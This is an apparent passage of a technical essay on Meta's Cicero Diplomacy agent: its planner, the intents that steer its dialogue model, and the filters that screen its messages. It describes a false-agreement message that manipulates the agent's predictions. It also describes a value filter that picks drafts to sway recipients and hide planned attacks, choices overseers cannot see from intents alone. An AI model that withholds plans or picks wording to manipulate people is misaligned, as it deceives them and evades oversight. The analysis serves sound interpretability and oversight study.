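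The planner considers only actions that are at least one tenth as probable as the most likely action, under both piKL's prediction for the recipient and the imitation intent model. Of these, it picks the one with the highest expected score for Cicero, assuming that Cicero plays its chosen move. If no action qualifies, it picks the imitation intent model's most likely action.

Suppose Cicero is France again, about to write to England, with these invented figures for some of England's actions:

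| England's action | piKL | Imitation intent model | France's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds in the North Sea | 45% | 40% | 0.15 |
| Supports France into Holland | 20% | 30% | 0.19 |
| Supports France into Holland and attacks Sweden | 25% | 1% | 0.20 |
| Supports France into Holland and leaves its own coast open | 2% | 5% | 0.24 |

The cutoffs are 4.5% for piKL and 4% for the imitation intent model. Leaving the coast open would suit France best, but its probability under piKL is below the cutoff because it is bad for England. The attack on Sweden makes sense for England, but it falls below the intent model's cutoff because people don't bring it up in conversations like this one. That leaves the first two actions, and the planner picks the support for Holland because it has the higher expected score for France.

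In this example, piKL assigns more than twice as much probability to England holding as to the move in the intent. The recipient's half of an intent is therefore a proposal with some chance of success, and it often differs from what Cicero predicts the recipient will do. That prediction is in the piKL probabilities, which the dialogue model never receives. The training labels also tended to reflect what a message proposed.

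The intent also covers the next movement turn, but the planner doesn't use search to choose those orders. The imitation intent model fills them in for both players with the most likely continuation of this turn's orders. Brown and colleagues explain that the future board is too uncertain for search to be worth the time. The next turn's orders therefore reflect what people in Cicero's position would probably be discussing, and Cicero hasn't compared even its own orders for that turn with alternatives.

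### How a message changes the plan

Bakhtin and colleagues show how the planner responds to three different replies in the same position. Cicero is playing France and has been fighting England. It has just suggested that they stop, so that England can concentrate on Russia and France on Italy.

In the first version, England agrees to leave the English Channel if France's fleet goes back to the North Atlantic. Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw to the North Sea. It moves its fleet back as agreed and starts moving armies away from the coast.

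In the second, England replies that France has been fighting it all game and can't be trusted. Cicero estimates about a 90% chance that England will attack. Cicero's fleet attacks Edinburgh, and its armies stay on the coast.

In the third, England agrees but also asks France to move its units out of Kiel and Holland, both supply centers. Cicero withdraws its fleet but keeps those units in place, because leaving would make it too vulnerable. The planner evaluates whole sets of orders rather than treating the reply as simply honest or dishonest, so it can accept the safe part of a proposal and reject the rest.

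These three replies come from one position that the team selected, but the league games show the same effect. Brown and colleagues counted how often one player ordered support for another player's move and the other player made that move. This happened 2.6 times per game between Cicero and its opponents. It would have happened 2.1 times if Cicero had given the orders it planned at the start of each turn, before anyone had written a message. The figure for the human players was 3.5, so Cicero's planning made some use of the conversations but less than people did.

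A planner that responds to messages can also be misled by them. In another of the team's examples, Cicero plays England, and the anchor policy assigns a probability of about 94% to convoying an army to Norway, the natural continuation of England's opening. Russia then writes, "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!", although England has not agreed to this. After the message, the anchor policy assigns 85% to a convoy to Belgium, which is what Russia wants.

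According to the team, people normally send such messages only after a real agreement. The thanks and the move therefore appear together in the training data, and the model can't infer that the agreement caused both. Meta AI describes the same trick, in which a player says they are "glad we agreed" that the agent will move its unit out of Paris. An agent that only imitated people might then leave Paris undefended.

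The rule for Cicero's own move suggests that planning removes this weakness only when the bad move would lower its expected score enough, although the supplement says planning eliminates it. Suppose that after the false thanks, the anchor policy gives 85% to a convoy to Belgium and 3% to a convoy to Norway. Cicero then goes to Norway as long as that is worth at least 0.01 more in expected score. A serious blunder like abandoning Paris would lower the expected score by far more than that, so the trick fails. But a false message could still decide which of two moves of nearly equal value Cicero plays.

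### What a reader of the plan can see

Someone with a log of the planning cycle could read up to about 35 actions for each player, the anchor policy's probability for each action, piKL's revised probability, and the expected scores. They could then tell whether Cicero kept its units in Kiel because leaving lowered its expected score or because the anchor policy gave leaving a low probability. They could also see what probability Cicero assigned to England accepting a proposal.

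The effect of a message is also fairly easy to trace. The value network and the self-play network do not take dialogue as input, so a message can affect Cicero's own move only through the anchor policy and the one candidate that the imitation intent model adds. A reader can run the planner with and without the false thanks from Russia and see which probabilities change.

But a reader can't tell from the log why the anchor policy gives a move an 85% probability, or why a position is worth 0.13 to England, because both numbers come from neural networks. In the Belgium example, the log would show the sudden jump in probability, but the explanation about thanks and agreements is a hypothesis the team formed by thinking about the training data.

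The expected scores are more opaque than the probabilities, because the planner simulates only one turn and relies on the value network to estimate the rest of the game. If Cicero prefers a position because it would allow an attack on Munich two years later, the log contains only a slightly higher score. The log contains no long-term plan, even when Cicero's messages discuss one.

People can still make good use of numbers they can't explain. Wongkamjan and colleagues, for example, built a lie detector on Cicero's expected scores. In a test on 1,000 messages, its only false alarm was a German promise not to interfere with a Russian move. The scores showed that Germany could gain in the short term by breaking the promise, but it kept its word. An expected score shows what a player would gain from an action, but a planner also needs something like the anchor policy to estimate whether people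 will take it.

*DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) later used piKL in a way that makes it harder to see why a move was chosen. It ran piKL in advance to produce training data for a language model, which then chose orders one unit at a time in games without talking. The model beat Cicero at that version of the game with 1.5% as much training data. Its training target combines how good an order is with how likely people are to play it, so the model's probabilities reflect only the combination. Cicero's planner stores the two separately, which lets a reader see which of them decided a move.

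## How an intent shapes the wording, and what it leaves out

The dialogue model has to turn the intent, a list of orders, into a message a person might send another player. It also takes in a lot of other text, any of which can change what it writes.

### What goes into a message

Brown and colleagues report that the model receives the intent along with Cicero's conversations with all six other players, the units and centers on the board, recent orders, votes for a draw, the game's settings, the time since the last message, and a player rating from 1 to 5. The input holds at most 2,048 tokens (short words or parts of longer ones), so in a long game the model can't take in the whole conversation.

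In training, the rating input gave the skill level of the person who wrote the message. During play, the team always set it to 5 so that Cicero would write like the top fifth of players.

The model writes one token at a time. If *z* is the intent, *x* is the rest of the input and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on are the tokens of the message, then

*P*(*y* | *x*, *z*) = Πₖ *P*(*y*ₖ | *x*, *z*, *y*₁ … *y*ₖ₋₁).

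Cicero draws each token at random from the most likely ones that together make up 90% of the probability, so the same input can produce different messages.

An agent that only imitated people could use the same model. It would sample an intent that a person might have in this position, and then a message to go with it:

*P*(*y* | *x*) = Σ_z *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*) *P*(*z* | *x*).

In Cicero, the planner chooses the intent, which sets the orders a message should go with. The message is still a sample of what people write, so the planner doesn't control which of those orders it mentions, how polite it is, or what excuse it gives.

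It's hard to tell whether the intent affected a given message. In the training example where Turkey asks Austria for support into the Ionian Sea, Turkey has already written "my moves are AEG - ION" earlier in the conversation. The intent and the earlier message both contain the move, so a model that ignored the intent could have written the same request. Isolating the intent's effect requires changing it while keeping the rest of the input the same.

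### One position, three intents

Bakhtin and colleagues report one such experiment, in which Cicero plays England and they gave the dialogue model three different intents in the same position. The table paraphrases the resulting messages.

| England's plan | To France | To Germany | To Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convoy an army to Belgium with French and German support, and take Norway without offending Russia | Asks for support into Belgium | Asks for support into Belgium and predicts that France will fall quickly | Mentions a chance at Belgium and asks how Germany will open |
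| Convoy an army to Norway and move into the Barents Sea against Russia | Asks what the plan is for Belgium | Announces both moves | Asks whether Russia minds an army in Norway |
| Convoy an army to Norway and support France into Belgium | Offers support into Belgium | Asks whether Germany will block Russia | Asks whether Russia minds an army in Norway |

The messages to France show the effect best. England asks for help in Belgium when it plans to go there itself, and offers help when it plans for France to go. Only the intent differs, so this is a small causal test, and it shows that the intent changes the message.

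The test is very small, though. The team chose the position and printed one message for each combination of plan and recipient. Because Cicero samples its messages at random, two messages written from the same intent would also differ, and the figure doesn't show by how much. A fuller test would draw a hundred messages from each intent and count how often the proposal changed. Chance is still unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since England asks for support into Belgium only under the plan that needs it.

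England sends Russia the same message, word for word, under the last two plans, although one of them includes a move against Russia. England tells Germany about the Barents Sea order but doesn't tell Russia. Nothing in the intent marks that order as a secret, so the model presumably learned from human messages that people don't announce an attack to its target. Someone reading only the message couldn't tell which of the two plans produced it, though the omission would be obvious to anyone who also had the intent.

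### How often the wording fits the plan

For a broader measure, two Diplomacy experts rated messages in 126 positions. They compared the full dialogue model with one that had no intents and with a plain language model that was given only the conversation. They rated the messages before any filtering. The counts in brackets are converted from the published percentages.

| What the model received | Fits the board | Fits the plan | Notably high quality | Perplexity |
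|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.9% (78) | 76.2% (96) | 20.6% (26) | 8.02 |
| Board and past orders added | 84.1% (106) | 83.3% (105) | 29.4% (37) | 7.94 |
| Intent added | 87.3% (110) | 92.9% (117) | 37.3% (47) | 7.70 |

The intent accounts for only part of the 92.9% message-intent agreement, since the plain language model agreed with the plan 76.2% of the time without access to it. Many messages can't contradict a plan because they don't discuss one. Cicero's plans are also fairly humanlike, so a model that imitates people will often suggest the same moves without seeing the plans.

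Adding intents removed a little over half of the remaining conflicts, reducing them from 21 messages to 9. With only 126 positions, the full model's true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 87% to 96%. Intents probably do help, but the gain could be anywhere from 2 to 17 percentage points if the two rows are treated as separate samples. The gain in high-quality messages, from 37 to 47, could be chance.

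Both raters were authors of the paper. They knew that a model had written every message but not which model, so they couldn't simply favor their own system. (They might sometimes have guessed, if messages written from an intent were more specific.)

The raters also picked the positions, from human games the model hadn't trained on, for what Brown and colleagues call "interestingness". A message probably has more ways to contradict the plan in an interesting position than in a quiet one. In ordinary positions, all three models might agree with the plan more often and differ less from each other. On the other hand, people wrote the conversations leading up to these messages. In a live game, the input includes Cicero's own earlier messages, and Bakhtin and colleagues warn that a short or incoherent message makes more such messages likely.

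### What a small change in perplexity means

The last column of the table gives each model's perplexity, a measure that doesn't depend on raters. The team set aside 20,563 human messages during training and measured how well each model predicted them. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average of −log *P* over all the tokens, where *P* is the probability the model assigned to each token. At a perplexity of 8, the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones.

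The published perplexities, 7.94 without the intent and 7.70 with it, have natural logarithms of 2.072 and 2.041. Giving the model the intent therefore reduces its uncertainty about what a person will write next by about 0.03 nats per token (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms), or roughly 1.5%. This conversion doesn't appear in the paper.

The 1.5% saving is small, but it's an average over every token, including ones an intent can't help much with, such as "hey", "to" and the second half of "Burgundy". The intent should matter at the few tokens that express the plan, like the name of a province.

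If a typical message has 20 tokens, the saving is about 0.6 nats per message. If half of all messages mention no moves and save nothing, the others save about 1.2 nats each. If all of that falls on a single place name, the right name becomes about 3.4 times as likely, for example 85% instead of 25%. These assumptions are rough, but they show how a model can follow its intent closely on the words that matter even though the average saving per token is small.

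The results of adding the board support this reading. Adding it lowered the model's loss by only about 0.01 nats per token, a third as much as adding the intent did, but raised the share of messages that fitted the board from 62% to 84%.

The 0.03 nats figure is an imperfect measure of how well Cicero's wording follows its plans. The labels in the comparison came from the intent annotation model, which had already read each message it labeled, so the figure reflects how much of a human message its own label captures. In play, the planner supplies the intent before any message exists, and the perplexities don't cover that case.

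### Why the simulated games can't settle it

Cicero's simulated score against imitation agents didn't fall when Brown and colleagues removed the intents and filters together, even though intents should help an agent win if they improve its messages. The team ran 280 games for each version, 40 with each great power. The other versions they tried help explain the result.

| Version playing six imitation agents | Average score |
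|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% ± 1.7 |
| Intents kept, nonsense filters off | 35.8% ± 1.8 |
| No intents, all filters off | 35.5% ± 1.8 |
| Cicero, sending about four times as many messages | 50.4% ± 1.9 |
| The same, with no intents and all filters off | 52.0% ± 1.9 |
| Cicero, sending no messages | 13.7% ± 1.2 |

Removing the intents alone was probably hard, because 12 of the 16 classifiers that screen for nonsense take the intent as part of their input. The second row of the table comes closer to isolating the intents. With the nonsense filters off, keeping them gave 35.8% and removing them gave 35.5%, which is no difference at all. (Even this isn't exact, since the version without intents had lost its other filters too.)

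The number of messages mattered far more. Sending about four times as many raised Cicero's score by 18 points, and sending none lowered it by the same amount. This fits the team's explanation that imitation agents reward a higher number of messages, so turning off the filters helps even if the extra messages are bad.

Opponents that plan are harder to win over with talk. Against six copies of Cicero, the version without intents scored 14.5%, and one that sent more messages scored 15.7%. Both were within the margin of error of 14.3%, the equal share that an ordinary Cicero gets by definition. So in this setting, writing messages without a plan did not measurably lower the score.

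That result is stronger evidence against intents than the one with imitation agents. This may be because Cicero's planner gets little out of a well-formed message. A person who receives an impossible proposal may stop trusting the sender for the rest of the game, but Cicero doesn't model how a message affects a relationship over time. A convincing test would hold the number of messages fixed and use human partners.

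### What a list of orders can't express

Much of what people write in Diplomacy doesn't propose a move. The annotators for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* found no intended move in just under half of the human utterances they reviewed. Not all the rest contained an actual move, because the annotators also recorded things like offers of alliance.

Another 562 of the 8,878 utterances were agreements that didn't say what the speaker was agreeing to. An intent is very useful for these, because a reader can't tell from "Sure" alone what was agreed to, but can see from the accompanying list of orders what Cicero expects both players to do.

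For most other messages, the intent determines little of the content. Players ask each other what Turkey has been saying, complain about last turn's attack, or ask how the other person is doing. Cicero writes such messages too, because it learned from people who did. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that their intents gave Cicero limited control over asking questions, explaining its actions and choosing what information to reveal.

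Cicero asks questions because a person might have asked them, but its planner never identifies a need for the information and assigns no value to the answer. For example, under one of England's plans, Cicero asked Russia how Germany was going to open.

The reasons Cicero gives have the same problem, and they look more like evidence about the plan. When Cicero writes "because", the dialogue model fills in the rest with something plausible. The planner's expected scores are reasons of a sort, but the dialogue model doesn't receive them. Brown and colleagues found that the model was poor at explaining a complicated set of orders, and they trained a filter on bad justifications.

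A negotiation from one of the team's test games shows how Cicero's messages mix orders with other material. Cicero, playing France, tells Turkey that it needs Tunis and that Turkey can take Serbia and Rome instead. Turkey calls those targets impossible but gives in after Cicero proposes a route. One fleet would move from Greece to the Ionian Sea and another from the Ionian to the Tyrrhenian Sea. Turkey would then take Rome in the fall, after which, Cicero says, "Austria collapses".

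Turkey's two fleet moves are the kind of orders an intent contains for the recipient, and the attack on Rome could come from the orders for the next turn. Cicero's insistence on Tunis and its forecast about Austria don't correspond to anything in a list of orders. This exchange shows the design at its best, since the orders seem to have been most of what persuaded Turkey, which had objected that the targets were out of reach.

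In another test game, Cicero plays Austria, and Italy asks for its long-term thoughts. Cicero recommends a Lepanto, an Italian attack on Turkey by sea, because Turkey has committed so heavily against Russia. The advice is sensible, but an intent cannot include a plan that covers several turns or the judgment about Turkey and Russia behind it.

The intent helps least with small talk. The dialogue model tended to make things up about its personal life, earlier games and the website, because people talk about these and nothing in its input covers them. The team blocked about a hundred words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "internet", but Cicero still told one opponent about a girlfriend.

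The intent also has little to do with whether Cicero writes at all. A separate model, the message scheduler, decides this from the board and the conversations, without the intent. The team also added two rules. Under the first, Cicero tried to message everyone at least once a turn in the first two game years. Under the second, it tried to message a player whenever its first intent of the turn had either of them supporting or convoying the other, or both attacking the same opponent. After the first two years, the second rule accounted for less than about 16% of Cicero's messages. To explain why Cicero sent the others, a reader would have to examine the scheduler, which is another neural network.

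In fast games, Cicero reused an intent for several messages if nobody had written to it in the meantime. Those messages shared the same plan, so the plan can't explain the differences between them.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Concept bottleneck models, used in image recognition, are a stricter version of Cicero's design. To identify a bird, one network predicts labeled concepts, such as wing color and beak shape, from a photograph. A second network then predicts the species from those concepts alone. If the model gets the wing color wrong, a user can correct it and see whether the answer changes. Because nothing else is supposed to reach the second network, the concepts should account for the whole answer.

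Cicero's intent isn't a bottleneck in this sense, because the board, the conversations and the rating go straight to the dialogue model.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that concept bottleneck models usually don't have one either. Training makes the part of the network assigned to a concept predict that concept, but doesn't stop it from carrying other information. The difference between 0.83 and 0.87 for "red wing" might tell the second network something about the bird's size. In the worst case, this part of the network could encode the entire photograph and still meet the training objective. Researchers call this leakage. (Bakhtin and colleagues use "information leakage" for a different problem, where a message gives Cicero's plan away to an enemy.)

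Cicero is well protected against this kind of leakage. Its intent is a string of orders in the game's notation, with no decimals that could carry extra information. The planner and the dialogue model were also trained separately, so training never rewarded the planner for encoding information for the dialogue model in its choice of orders.

The absence of leakage doesn't show that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a set of benchmarks for concept bottleneck models, compares four designs on how much more their predicted concepts reveal about the answer than the true concepts would. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scores 0.052 and the leakiest design 0.108. Another design scores just 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image and bypasses its concepts. A dialogue model that ignored its intents would also get an excellent score. The evidence that Cicero's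 model doesn't ignore them comes from swapping the intents and from the drop in conflicts with the plan.

The closer parallel to Cicero is a concept model with a side channel, an extra path that lets information bypass the concepts. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) measure how much a model depends on this path by replacing the side channel's content with something unrelated to the input and counting how often the prediction stays the same. They find that leading models trained only for accuracy depend heavily on the side channel.

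The same test would work for Cicero. One could keep the intent, swap in a conversation from an unrelated game, and count how often the new message proposes the same moves. The published ablation instead removes the intent and keeps everything else. It shows what the intent adds, but not how much the message would change if the model had only the intent.

Cicero's side channels have one advantage over those that Debot and Marra study, which are usually strings of numbers that mean nothing to a person. Everything that goes into Cicero's dialogue model is readable text. But a reader can't see which part of that text prompted a particular sentence.

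A strict bottleneck would also have made Cicero useless as a conversationalist. A model that wrote only from a list of orders couldn't answer other players' questions, because it wouldn't receive them. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues more generally that real sets of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model restricted to them will perform badly. On a bird-recognition task with 22 concepts, a model limited to those concepts got 48% of species right. A model with 500 additional unlabeled values got 73% right and predicted the concepts about equally well.

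Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) made a similar choice for text in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Their model, Steerling-8B, passes its predictions through a library of more than 33,000 concepts, which lets a reader calculate exactly how much each concept contributed to a word. The concepts don't account for all of a prediction, but the residual is a smaller share in larger models. Cicero has no such breakdown, although anyone running the model could compare a word's probability with and without a given order in the intent.

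Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the extra information covers what the concepts miss and the information about each concept stays in the part of the model that a user edits when correcting it. Even then, the network that makes the final prediction has to learn to respond to corrections, so he proposes training it to give good answers when all the concepts are correct. Cicero's dialogue model was trained in a similar way, since every message it learned from came with a complete labeled intent. By Espinosa Zarlenga's argument, it should respond well when it receives a complete new plan from the planner.

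Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, prove that correcting a concept can make the answer worse by any amount, even when one of the two conditions holds exactly and the other very nearly does. This can happen because the correction changes the concept but not the side channel, and the network may combine the two badly. Espinosa Zarlenga's training reduces the harm when a user corrects every concept, but doesn't reliably prevent it when a user corrects only some of them, as people normally do.

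Editing a single order in Cicero's intent can mislead. Suppose someone wants to know what Turkey would write if its fleet stayed in the Aegean, so they change that order to a hold and rerun the dialogue model. The rest of the intent still has Austria supporting a move to the Ionian and Turkey trying the move again next spring, and the conversation still contains "my moves are AEG - ION". The model may well still produce a message asking for support into the Ionian. That wouldn't prove that intents have no effect on its messages, because the edited intent no longer describes a coherent plan.

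The planner avoids most of this by supplying complete sets of orders, but it can't change messages Cicero has already sent. When Cicero changes its plan mid-turn, the conversation still contains messages that argued for the old one. In one test game, Cicero, playing Austria, asked Italy whether it could move an army from Apulia to Venice. Later it wrote that it was "not a fan of the move to Venice", and Italy noticed the reversal, writing, "You suggested I move to Venice!" Brown and colleagues don't say whether a new intent caused the reversal.

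## How messages that contradict the plan are filtered out

Even when the dialogue model was given an intent, experts rated about 7% of its unfiltered messages as conflicting with the plan. Cicero therefore wrote several drafts and ran them through filters before sending one.

### Comparing a draft with Cicero's own orders

The intent-correspondence filter measures whether a draft makes Cicero's planned orders look less likely. It uses a model that predicts a player's orders from the board and the conversation, much as the anchor policy does. If *a* is Cicero's planned action for the current turn, *D* the conversation and *m* the draft, the filter computes

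Δ(*m*) = *P*(*a* | board, *D*, *m*) − *P*(*a* | board, *D*)

and rejects the draft if Δ is below −0.005.

Suppose Cicero is Germany and plans to move its army from Munich to Burgundy. Before the draft, the model gives Germany's full set of planned orders a 12% chance. A draft promising to keep the army in Munich might lower that chance to 1%, so the filter rejects it. But a friendly draft that mentions no moves might lower the chance to 11%, and the filter would reject that draft too, because a fall of one percentage point is twice the limit.

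The limit is a drop of half a percentage point, whatever the starting probability. If the model initially gave the planned orders only a 0.4% chance, no draft could lower it by 0.5 points, so even a flat denial of the move to Burgundy would pass. Starting probabilities that low may not be rare, since the prediction covers every German unit at once and the planner also considers moves that people seldom make. A surprise attack is a likely case, and it's where a false message does the most harm. This weakness follows from the rule as Brown and colleagues describe it, but they don't report how often it came up.

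The filter also ignores most of the intent, because it scores only Cicero's own orders for the current turn. A draft that asks England for the wrong support, or describes the wrong plan for next turn, is rejected only if it also makes Cicero's current orders look less likely.

### Twenty mismatches in 1,013 messages

The team chose the limit using 1,013 messages from five games that an early version of Cicero had played against people. Annotators had marked 20 of them as conflicting with their intents. The filter caught 65% of those and also rejected 24% of the other messages, which gives roughly these counts:

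| | Conflicts with the intent | Fits the intent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 13 | 238 | 251 |
| Passed | 7 | 755 | 762 |
| Total | 20 | 993 | 1,013 |

The filter therefore reduced the share of mismatches from 2.0% to 0.9%, and it rejected about 18 sound messages for each mismatch it caught. The dialogue model can always write another draft, which limits the harm of rejecting a sound one. In the league's fast games, Cicero took 10 to 30 seconds to generate a message.

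The main article by Brown and colleagues gives the 24% rejection rate as a share of all messages, while the supplement gives it as a share of messages without a mismatch. The difference hardly matters, because on the article's wording the filter rejected about 230 messages without a mismatch instead of 238, and mismatches still make up 0.9% of the messages that passed.

The small number of mismatches matters more. The filter caught 13 out of 20, so its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 85%. Mismatches would make up 1.5% of the messages that pass at the low end of that range and 0.4% at the high end. The article calls these messages a test set, but the team had used them to choose the limit, so the results probably overstate the filter's performance a little. A different limit wouldn't have helped much, because the filter's score ranks a random mismatch and a random sound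 message correctly 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The 0.9% also depends on how common mismatches are before filtering. If 7% of drafts conflicted with the plan, as in the experts' ratings, the same filter would leave about 3.4%. Those raters had picked interesting positions, so the rate in ordinary play was probably lower. Cicero sent 5,277 messages in the league, so 0.9% would be about 50, or a little more than one per game, and 3.4% would be about 180, or four to five per game. The article acknowledges that Cicero occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans, but doesn't give a count.

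In the league, this filter rejected 18.78% of the messages the dialogue model generated. Most of them probably weren't real contradictions, since only about 5% of the messages it rejected in the earlier test were. A Diplomacy expert who reviewed five self-play games also found that most of the rejected messages didn't clearly conflict with the intent, but thought they were either bad or "generic waffle" and that the conversation was better without them.

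The expert also found no case in those five games where the filter had blocked a contradiction that would have helped Cicero.

Jonathan Gray wrote through the MetaAI_Official account that the model filters out "the most egregious cases" of Cicero's messages not matching its intended action. This description is fair, since the filter missed about a third of the mismatches in its calibration set.

### Sixteen classifiers for nonsense

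A message can fit the plan and still make no sense. *AUTOREPLY* (Shi, Dinan and colleagues, 2023) gives examples from smaller Diplomacy dialogue models playing each other. In one, Germany says it will move a fleet to the Helgoland Bight so it can take Belgium, but the move doesn't help it do that. In another, England offers Germany support it cannot give. Experienced players marked 12% of the messages as nonsense. Most of the examples look fine to anyone who doesn't check the board.

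To train classifiers to detect bad messages, Cicero's team created many examples by corrupting good messages. A simple program swapped names, so that "Move to Paris this turn" might become "Move to Picardy this turn". To create non-sequiturs, the team deleted one to three earlier messages from the conversation, so that the reply no longer followed from what came before it. The team also blanked out half the words in a message and had a small language model fill them in without seeing the board or the conversation, which produced plausible but often wrong messages. It made further sets of examples to target miscounted units, errors in negations such as "can't", and bad reasons after words like "because".

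People designed the types of damage that made messages in the training set invalid, and software applied them. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, in a 2022 article for Communications of the ACM, describe the set less exactly as a hand-constructed collection of invalid messages. Their broader point holds, because designing the damage required knowing which mistakes a Diplomacy agent makes.

Each of the 16 classifiers learned to tell human messages from one or more kinds of bad messages. Twelve of them also took the intent as input. If the small model had filled a blank with Picardy where the human had written Paris, the intent would still describe a move to Paris, so a classifier could learn to treat the mismatch as a sign of a bad message. These twelve may also have caught some conflicts with the plan, including conflicts over the recipient's orders, which the intent-correspondence filter doesn't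 score. The 0.9% estimate doesn't account for this possible effect.

Cicero discarded a draft message if any classifier's score was above its threshold. The team tuned the thresholds on 1,448 messages from development games, 348 of which experts had labeled as nonsense. The chosen thresholds caught 90% of the nonsense but rejected 63% of all messages. That means they also rejected about 600 of the 1,100 sensible messages. Of the roughly 530 messages that passed, about 34 were nonsense. On a separate set of 362 messages, the classifiers caught 83% of the nonsense.

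In the league, the classifiers together rejected 53% of drafts. No single classifier rejected more than 20%, so the total depended on many of them catching different messages. The classifier for bad reasons was among the strictest, rejecting 18.8%. It had learned to distinguish reasons written by people from those written by a weak model, but it didn't check them against the planner's calculations, so a convincing reason could pass even if it was irrelevant to the plan.

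Strict filtering could also favor short messages with little content, since a message like "ok" is rarely wrong. The team checked for this and found that the median length of the messages that passed was 7.3% lower. Among messages of at least 30 characters, it was only 1.7% lower. A separate rule blocked any draft under 20 characters if it would be Cicero's first message to that player in the turn, or if the previous one was also that short. In a sample of 1,330 drafts from the league, this rule blocked 10%. Together with rules against things like repetition and offensive language, it blocked 15.5%.

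Shi and colleagues, who included several members of Cicero's team, later tried to filter messages without separate classifiers. They had the dialogue model estimate how likely the recipient was to answer with something like "I don't understand your message". Cicero's lie score used the same method with accusations of lying. In a test on 588 messages, 2,805 such replies found by a search together scored an F1 of 36.9 out of 100, compared with 37.5 for a trained classifier. Both scores are low, and at least 70% of the messages that each method flagged were fine. The replies might still be easier for a person to use than a classifier's probability, because a reply like "I can't do that" hints at what is wrong with a draft.

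### How the contradiction over Venice got through

None of these filters blocked Cicero's reversal over Venice, when it objected to an Italian move it had suggested itself. Italy had agreed to the original plan, which also moved its army in Venice to Piedmont. After the reversal, Italy confirmed that this army would hold instead. The contradiction seems to have led Italy to give up the plan.

The intent-correspondence filter was unlikely to catch this because it scores only Austria's orders, and both of Cicero's messages were about Italian armies. The later message may even have matched Cicero's intent when it was sent, if the planner had since changed the moves it chose for Italy.

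The later message contradicted the earlier one. The nonsense classifiers were meant to catch such contradictions, and most of them took the conversation as input. Their training included messages with altered negations, which resemble this mistake, but the later message still passed. Brown and colleagues print the exchange as an example of the filters failing.

A person checking Cicero's messages one at a time could also miss a reversal between two of them. If each message matched its own intent, both would pass, and the person would have to compare the two intents to notice the reversal.

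### Choosing drafts by their effect on the recipient

An honest, sensible message can still reveal a planned attack. Brown and colleagues compare this to telling an opponent in rock-paper-scissors that you are going to play rock.

The value filter is meant to prevent this. It starts with eight drafts. For each one, the planner adds the draft to the conversation, recomputes the anchor policy, and runs piKL again to predict what the recipient would do after reading it. The draft's value is Cicero's expected score from its planned action *a*, averaged over the recipient's possible actions *b*:

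*V*(*m*) = Σ_b *P*(*b* | *D*, *m*) *u*(*a*, *b*).

Suppose Cicero is France and plans to move a fleet into the English Channel. Its expected score is 0.20 if England leaves the Channel open and 0.14 if England blocks the move. If Cicero sends a draft that mentions the fleet, the planner predicts a 70% chance that England blocks, which gives an expected score of 0.158. If it sends a draft that discusses only Italy, the predicted chance is 20% and the expected score is 0.188.

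The filter acts only when the choice of draft seems to matter, meaning the best and worst of the eight differ by at least 0.007 or by a factor of at least 1.1. It then removes the three lowest, and Cicero picks at random from the other five. The team set these thresholds so that the filter would act about 15% of the time.

Cicero chose at random from the five highest-scoring drafts instead of always picking the top one, because the team wanted to avoid the worst blunders without restricting the dialogue too much. This method doesn't maximize value, although Meta AI's summary of Cicero lists "maximize value" among the purposes of filtering.

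Choosing at random from all eight drafts would pick one of the three removed ones 37.5% of the time. If the filter acted 15% of the time, it therefore changed which message Cicero sent in about 5.6% of cases, or about seven of the 128 messages Cicero sent in an average game.

To test the filter, Diplomacy experts compared kept and removed drafts in 127 situations. When they had a preference, they chose the kept draft 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The test measured the experts' opinions of the messages, not whether recipients acted on them as the planner had predicted.

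The formula can favor persuasive messages as well as prevent leaks. If France wants England's support into Holland, a draft that makes England more likely to give it gets a higher value, just as a draft that doesn't mention the Channel does. The filter therefore fits both of the descriptions given of it. The main article presents it as protection against leaks, and in the supplement Brown and colleagues also describe it as choosing messages that "influence the partner's policy to be beneficial to the agent".

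When Cicero plans an attack, the intent-correspondence filter tends to reject a promise not to attack, because the promise makes the planned orders look less likely. The value filter tends to remove a draft that gives the attack away. The drafts most likely to pass both filters are therefore about something else. Noam Brown, posting as MetaAI_Official, wrote that Cicero might "strategically withhold details of its plans" from a player it had chosen to attack. The filters help produce this behavior, although the dialogue model probably also learned it from the people it imitated.

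### A reason the intent doesn't record

France's intent included a move into the Channel, but the message Cicero sent contained only some remarks about Italy. Cicero had also drafted a message mentioning the fleet, and dropped it because England would probably have blocked the move. Both drafts came from the same intent, so a reader comparing that intent with the sent message couldn't tell that the other draft existed or why Cicero rejected it.

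This limits how well the plan explains Cicero's messages. The intent does show one kind of influence, because the recipient's half contains what Cicero would like the recipient to do. But Cicero also sometimes chooses among wordings by their predicted effect, and the intent is the same whether or not it did so. Only one message in 18 is chosen this way, but a reader with only the intents can't tell which ones, and they come from the situations where the planner predicts that wording will matter most. Anyone overseeing a negotiating agent would want to look at those messages first.

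Cicero computes all of this explicitly, so its developers could log it. A complete record would hold the eight drafts, the predicted response to each, and their values. The reader would see that mentioning the fleet raised the chance of a block from 20% to 70% and lowered Cicero's expected score by 0.03. This record would explain the choice better than the intent explains most messages.

Wongkamjan and colleagues have shown that outsiders can compute similar scores, even for messages Cicero didn't write. For their lie detector, they used Cicero's value function to calculate what they call the edge of a proposal from player *j* to player *i*:

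*u*ⱼ(*â*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ) − *u*ⱼ(*a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ).

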